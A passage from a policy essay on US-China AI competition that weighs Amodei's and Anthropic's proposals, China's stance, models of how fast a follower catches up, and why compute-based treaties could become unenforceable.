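In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within two days. The rejection was predictable, since Amodei proposed that China's rivals slow down together while making it harder for China to catch up.

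China's government hasn't rejected restraint as such. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply of chips and other components.

The draft treaty fits those demands better than Amodei's plan. China would have the same veto as the United States, and signatories could normally sell AI chips to one another. But the chip sales that might persuade China to sign would also speed up a secret Chinese programme. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to start if monitoring has its baseline cost.

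Anthropic took the opposite approach in a May 2026 policy paper, arguing that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its lead in compute. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that the company holds such beliefs like religious doctrine and will not consider contrary evidence. Gan's results partly support each approach. A follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, which makes an agreement easier to keep. But if the leader expects to win most of the control in a race, the follower has less to gain from a pause. If the leader's expected share rises from 50% to 60%, cooperation ends at month 2.9 instead of 18.9.

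China's open-weight developers want to lead, but so far they have mostly followed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that China couldn't remain a follower forever, and that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Brookings finds that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and cheap deployment because they lack the chips and capital of their American competitors. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks they stay close partly by using smuggled chips and renting American computing power through data centres abroad. Anthropic says they also distil American models.

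How Chinese companies follow American ones matters more than how far behind they are, because a company that relies on copying slows down when the leader does. DeepSeek had to do some of its own research to build R1, since OpenAI had kept o1's method secret. In Gan's model, a follower that stays six months behind through its own research alone catches a halted leader in six months instead of 12. Chinese companies probably fall somewhere between pure copying and independent research, and pausing American training to find out where would be risky.

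### How governments could lose the option

Governments that don't want such an agreement now may want one later, when it may no longer work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) starts from the draft by Scher and colleagues and examines what could make such an agreement impossible.

He counts better methods among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse. Estimates of how fast they reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the higher rate, a government would have to cut its training limit to a tenth of its original level after seven months to keep it equally strict. If one consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model, no limit on FLOP would work.

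A government might respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but chips are also spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Companies and small research groups keep publishing better ways to train one model across many sites, so developers might eventually combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

A dangerous model that already exists is even harder to control. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or greatly help to build a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The developer also couldn't prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy, because training spreads copies across many chips.

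The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so such a model already fits on the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. If open models remain a few months behind the frontier, anyone with $500,000 of chips could soon run a model that does useful AI research. The US and China would then have to monitor much smaller clusters or accept that some of the research the agreement bans will continue.

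Barnett considers some political obstacles easier to reverse, including a government's refusal to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He recommends cheap preparations that would not slow anyone down, such as tracking chips, encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying it, and exchanging the locations of large data centres with China. But a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect, so the prospect of an agreement could intensify the race before the agreement eased it.
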